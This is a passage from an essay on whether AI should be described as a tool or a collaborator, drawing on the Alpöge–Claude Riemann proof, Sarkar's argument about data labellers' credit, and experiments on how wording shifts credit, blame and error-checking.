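The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was such a problem until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), and Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed it with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach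 until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mowshowitz presents Claude as a teammate in his title, while Understanding AI omits Claude from its headline, as writers normally would with a tool.

On the tool view, Alpöge proved the hypothesis using Claude, as an astronomer discovers a planet using a telescope, and Anthropic gets credit for making the instrument. But a telescope doesn't take over the astronomer's reasoning, and by Alpöge's account Claude was well ahead at the end. The teammate view describes that stage better. Even so, Claude may not meet Collins and colleagues' standard for a partner, which is that people should be able to understand it. Nobody can read 17 million lines, and even the shorter version of 25 November has 76,000. A joint activity researcher would study Alpöge, Claude and the Lean checker together, and ask whether they would have succeeded with one of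 them missing. That is the most useful question for anybody who hopes to repeat the success, but answering it would not settle who deserves the credit.

All three views leave out people who took no part in the project. Proofs in Lean usually build on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written over many years. Claude also learned from generations of published mathematics. Farrell and colleagues' account puts these people at the centre, but it makes Alpöge one contributor among a great many and has difficulty explaining the discovery. No library contained the proof, so it could not have come from stored knowledge alone.

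The example is awkward for Sarkar too. Data labellers probably mattered less here than the people who wrote Mathlib, and it would be odd to say that either group proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already cite the theorems they use without making the people who proved them co-authors, so acknowledging the people behind a result is separate from deciding who, or what, produced it.

### What to say instead

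Sarkar recommends calling AI a tool instead of a collaborator, even though, by his own argument, the tool model of credit gives no credit to labellers. Saying "I wrote the report with an AI tool" leaves them out just as "I collaborated with AI" does.

Sarkar could answer that "tool" at least doesn't credit the machine with the work of the people whose skills it replays. The word also leads people to ask who made the tool, although most would answer with the name of a company. He concedes at the end that "collaborator" or "partner" is acceptable if the speaker acknowledges those people, which makes the acknowledgement more important than the noun. By that standard, a paper about "human-AI collaboration" that names its annotators and reports what they were paid does better than a paper about an "AI tool" that ignores them.

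The word "tool" doesn't reliably separate machines from people either. In *Human Tool* (2026), the AI organises a task and calls on a person when the task needs human input, so the person serves as the tool. Participants produced better work with less effort, and in interviews they said they felt more supported than managed. The paper's title still uses the phrase "human-agent collaboration" for this arrangement.

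"Instrument" is a little better, but a sampler, an electronic instrument that plays back recordings of other musicians, would fit Sarkar's argument about replay much more closely than a piano. The person playing the sampler makes the new piece, but the recorded musicians may have a claim to credit and payment for their sounds.

Sarkar's third formula, human-human collaboration "distanced and disguised", is the only one that mentions the people whom "human-AI collaboration" leaves out, but taken literally it is the least accurate. A labeller in Nairobi and an office worker in Ohio share no goal, never agreed to work together and don't know that the other exists. Nobody would say the American factory workers in Sarkar's coffee example collaborated with the Salvadorans who picked the beans. The formula is useful as a criticism of people who use the word "collaboration" too loosely, but Farrell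 and colleagues' "technically mediated relationship" is a better description.

### Provocateurs and tools for thought

Sarkar later proposed, in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), that AI should act as a "provocateur", which criticises a person's work instead of doing it. If someone asks about Thomas Jefferson's legacy, the AI might add questions that help them judge the answer, or map the arguments for and against. A provocateur is normally a person, so the term sounds like a product of the agentistic turn. Sarkar even writes that the collaboration metaphor "easily accommodates" the role, because good collaborators challenge each other. He mentions the objections to the metaphor only in passing, citing his own 2023 paper.

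The provocateur's design is more tool-like than its name. In the same article, Sarkar calls it a "tool of thought", a phrase that the computer scientist Kenneth Iverson used for notation, and says its interface should be less like chat. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (Sarkar, 2025) demonstrates a prototype in which an imaginary office worker called Clara reads a report and outlines a proposal while the program shows her critiques that she can dismiss. There is no chat box, and the program helps her "as a computer, and not as an ersatz human". The prototype fits his 2023 claim about accuracy, and is a more informative example of the kind of tool he wants than a hammer is. The blog post *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, by Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues, is less consistent because it uses the heading "Reimagining AI as a partner in reasoning", though with eight authors it is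 hard to know who chose it.

The later terms fit the 2023 claim about credit less well. They describe what AI does for its user, and none of the article, the talk or the blog post mentions data labellers. In the talk, the program generates a draft from Clara's outline, and Sarkar says that "she has written this document herself". He means that the judgements in it are hers. But this gives the tool's user all the credit and the people whose writing and labels made the draft possible none. On his website, Sarkar still calls "human-AI collaboration" a poor metaphor that is unfair to data workers in the Global South.

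## What the choice of words does

Sarkar did not test whether the word "collaboration" moves credit from people to machines. The closest thing to a test appeared three years earlier, and he does not cite it.

### The portrait that sold for $432,500

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500, after estimating its price at $10,000. Christie's advertised the picture as "not the product of a human mind", but Obvious, a Parisian art collective, had picked the image, printed it and marketed it. The algorithm was trained on paintings by Renaissance masters, using a method invented by machine-learning researchers. Obvious had also apparently reused code that Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist, had put online. Obvious received all the money from the sale, and did not share it with Barrat or the researchers.

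The sale prompted two experiments on how the public divides credit for such a work. Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. The Max Planck Society's *When artificial intelligence creates art* gives the number of participants as almost 600. Each participant read a story about an AI-made artwork with four human roles. An artist trained the algorithm, a curator chose the final image and took it to auction, a technologist wrote the learning algorithm, and a "crowd" produced the material it learned from. The crowd is the nearest equivalent to Sarkar's data labellers. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine. Participants rated how responsible each party was, including the AI, and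 divided the award or fine among the humans.

The first experiment measured how human-like each participant thought the AI was, without varying the wording. Participants above the median gave the AI an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from those below it. The above-median group also gave more responsibility to the technologist and the crowd, and no less to the artist.

The second experiment varied the description. In the tool version, the artist conceived the work and the AI followed simple commands. In the agent version, the AI conceived and created the work, and the human was merely its artistic collaborator. The table gives the effect of switching from "tool" to "agent". Each p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

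| Party | Responsibility | Share of the award or fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Rose | Not included |
| Artist | Fell | Fell |
| Technologist | Rose | Rose |
| Curator | No significant change (p = 0.261) | No significant change (p = 0.077) |
| Crowd | No significant change (p = 0.078) | No significant change (p = 0.273) |

The reported statistics imply that the statistically significant shifts in responsibility were fairly small, around 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers varied). The shifts in money were larger, at 0.5 to 0.6.

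So a description can shift credit, as Sarkar's argument requires. But the experiment doesn't support his specific claim that the people behind the training data lose credit. The person who lost credit was the artist, who in this story is the one using the AI. The technologist gained credit along with the machine, although Sarkar's argument implies that whatever the machine gains, the people behind it lose. If the same thing happens in offices, an employee who describes a chatbot as the author of her report gives up some of her own credit, and the software's developers gain some.

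The experiment could have missed a small effect of wording on the crowd, so the result for them does not rule one out. The two descriptions also differ in more than vocabulary. In one the artist had the idea and in the other the AI did, so anyone who believes the second has a good reason to give the artist less credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of human-like language from the effect of what the AI did.

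For labellers, the ranking may matter more than the wording. Participants put the artist first, then the curator, then the technologist and the crowd last, whichever description they had read, including the one that called the AI a tool. They ranked the crowd last even though some of them had probably done crowd work themselves, since companies also use Mechanical Turk to get data labelled.

### Later experiments on credit and blame

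More recent studies suggest that people pay attention to what a helper did as well as what it is called. Formosa, Bankins and colleagues (2025) surveyed 602 people about texts written with varying amounts of help in *Can ChatGPT be an author?*. According to *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), people gave the human writer less credit and less responsibility when the writer had more help, and this did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) found that 155 knowledge workers gave an AI less credit than a human partner for the same contribution. Sarkar's worry that people will give AI too much credit may therefore be overstated, since people like these already discount its share.

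The most encouraging result for Sarkar comes from *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment with 1,802 participants that the researchers repeated in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Some participants judged a person who had used a standard language model, and others judged a person whose model had received extra training on that person's earlier writing. Participants generally gave the user of the personalised model more credit for good results, so it mattered to them whose skill the model was reproducing. They might also credit strangers whose work trained a model if they were told about them, but the experiment did not test this. The type of model made little difference to how much participants blamed the user for harmful results.

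Blame shifts toward an AI when experimenters make it seem more like a person. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, researchers told some participants that an AI was called Tony, made intentional decisions and was "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar. Tony received more blame than an AI without these traits. However, participants had to divide exactly 100% of the responsibility among five parties, so any increase in Tony's share had to reduce someone else's, and the experiment can't show whether the total amount of blame is fixed.

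Responsibility does not seem to be a fixed total that humans and AI divide between them. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision in which the AI's part was small, moderate or large, and rated the human's and the AI's responsibility separately on a seven-point scale. When the AI's part was large rather than small, the human's rating was lower (3.87 instead of 5.56) and the AI's was higher (4.76 instead of 1.99). The AI gained considerably more responsibility than the human lost. That study varied the AI's actual role, as did *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026). In the second study, one party asked the other to make money, and the other decided to hack bank accounts. Participants put more of the blame on whichever party did the hacking, human or AI.

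### The employee called Alex-3

An experiment by a team including the researcher Emma Wiles and Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested the effect of the label more cleanly. According to Success, a business magazine, the team gave 1,261 managers and executives five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. One group was told that an unnamed AI tool had produced the documents, another that a colleague called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. The documents were identical across groups, so only the label could account for a difference in results.

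The label made little difference across the 813 responses that the team considered reliable, but it mattered among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, about 23% of the total. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reported that managers in that group detected about 16% fewer errors when the AI was labelled an "employee" rather than a "tool". BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) puts the fall at 18%, and adds that managers' accountability for errors dropped by 9 percentage points while the AI's rose by 8. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, one manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin, and people at that workplace say "Kevin made a mistake" when something goes wrong.

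The effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the full sample size suggests. If 23% of the reliable responses came from such companies, the comparison rests on fewer than 200 managers, or around 60 for each label. The researchers also couldn't assign managers to companies at random, and firms that put software on their organisation charts may differ from other firms in many ways. Even so, nearly a third of the managers surveyed framed AI as a teammate or employee, according to Fortune (2026).

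Wiles thinks the label changes what managers believe they are doing. A manager who drafts an email with a tool knows she is responsible for it, whereas one who delegates to an employee expects the employee to answer for the work. Wiles's point is about responsibility rather than credit, but it also suggests that describing AI in human terms can make people worse at their jobs.

### Whether "collaborator" helps the user

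Research on programmers suggests otherwise. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 54 developers at a large software company, in 27 matched pairs. Members of each pair had the same manager, seniority and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, far more than the other. Over two months in spring 2025, the median frequent user used it on 33 days and the median infrequent user on 5.5.

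Many of the frequent users called the AI tool a "teammate", "collaborator" or "assistant". Infrequent users more often saw it as a feature, such as a better form of search or code completion. The two groups also tended to react differently when the tool failed. One infrequent user asked it to change 15 files, ran into errors and went back to working by hand. A colleague on the same team had also struggled at first, typing a few words as if into Google, but had learned to "tell a short story" about the goal and what had already gone wrong.

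Jenna Butler, one of the researchers, explained the difference in an April 2026 Microsoft Research podcast, *Steering AI toward the work future we want*, using the same comparison as Sarkar. She said that people who think of AI as a hammer look for nails and ignore it the rest of the time, while people who think of it as a collaborator wonder whether they explained the task badly and try again.

This may be right, but interviews can't show whether the attitude or the heavy use came first. Thinking of Copilot as a collaborator may lead people to use it more. Or a developer who uses it on most working days may get better at it, start to have something like a conversation with it, and only then call it a teammate. A taste for experimenting could also lead to both the heavy use and the friendly vocabulary. Matching the pairs rules out differences between managers, but not differences in temperament,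 and the researchers interviewed everyone after these habits had formed. Miller and colleagues say that readers should not take phrases such as "leads to" as causal claims, and they suggest that long-term use may in turn affect how developers see the tool. The employer was also promoting AI heavily, so keen users may have picked up the company's way of talking about it.

To find out which came first, researchers would have to assign the metaphor at random. Rebecca Janssen, an economist at Microsoft, described such a comparison on the same podcast. One group received training that presented AI as something to collaborate with, and another received training in its technical features. Janssen said the first group had a better experience and "different outcomes".

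The experiment appears to be the one reported in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), which was conducted with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Janssen and the paper's four other authors all work for Microsoft. The paper's claims are much more cautious than the podcast's.

All the employees had Microsoft's Copilot. Those in the morning session learned about its interface and basic prompts. Those in the afternoon session learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and a "smart intern", and practised refining their requests over several turns. Each person then wrote a response to three concerns about AI at Gap, and an AI model graded the results. The afternoon group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the morning group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.223).

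The test was too easy to reveal much, since 68% of the documents got full marks. The researchers therefore compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77% with partnership training and 62% without. That difference is statistically significant, but they chose the measure after seeing how the scores had bunched at the top. Also, 55% of the partnership group and 37% of the other group handed in nothing. Depending on who dropped out, partnership training could have done anything from lowering the share of perfect scores by 10 percentage points to raising it by 31.

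The training did not clearly persuade anyone either. Belief in AI as a thought partner did not rise significantly more in the partnership group. That group did become keener on experimenting, but its initial enthusiasm was low. Earlier in the session, its members had worked in pairs and were required to talk through a plan on a video call, then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Many pairs never managed to meet, and the plans scored about five points lower out of 22 than those of pairs who worked as they liked. Farach and colleagues think the later change in beliefs was probably a recovery from this frustration.

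Even if the partnership training had clearly succeeded, it would be unclear how much the metaphor contributed, because the training also taught a technique. People who practise revising their requests may write better documents whatever they call the software. Janssen, for example, said on the Microsoft Research podcast that she usually tries to see AI as a tool, but goes back and forth with it instead of accepting the first answer.

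The kind of person an AI is compared to may also matter. A sensible manager checks an intern's work, and Jake Hofman, another Microsoft researcher on the podcast, said that examining an AI's output felt much like examining a student's. "Employee" suggests someone who needs less supervision. This might explain how talk of colleagues could encourage Copilot users to persist after an obvious failure but also make some managers less likely to notice a hidden one.

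Jaime Teevan, Microsoft's chief scientist, thought "collaborator" was useful because it reminds people that AI doesn't behave like ordinary, predictable software. But she wondered whether a human metaphor "limits our imagination". No human colleague can read what thousands of people have written and quickly combine it, so somebody who thinks of AI as a colleague may never ask for that. Teevan was looking for a better metaphor but had not found one.

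### Helping the user and crediting the labeller

The two sets of findings are compatible because Miller and colleagues studied how developers work, while Epstein and colleagues studied how onlookers assign credit afterwards. A developer who thinks of Copilot as a teammate may explain her problem more fully and get better code. She may also forget the programmers whose published code Copilot was trained on. Whether calling Copilot a teammate helps her is a separate question from whether it is fair to them. Sarkar can therefore accept that "collaborator" is useful and still object to it, and his opponents need more than productivity figures to answer him.

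None of these studies measured whether wording changes what data labellers earn or whether anybody acknowledges them. Epstein's experiments come closest, but the crowd and its money were fictional. A more direct test would describe the same AI product to different people as a collaborator, a tool, or a tool trained by named workers, and then ask what the workers who trained it deserve, though this would measure only opinion. AI companies and their contractors set labellers' pay, so a change in wording could affect wages only by influencing customers, regulators or the companies themselves.
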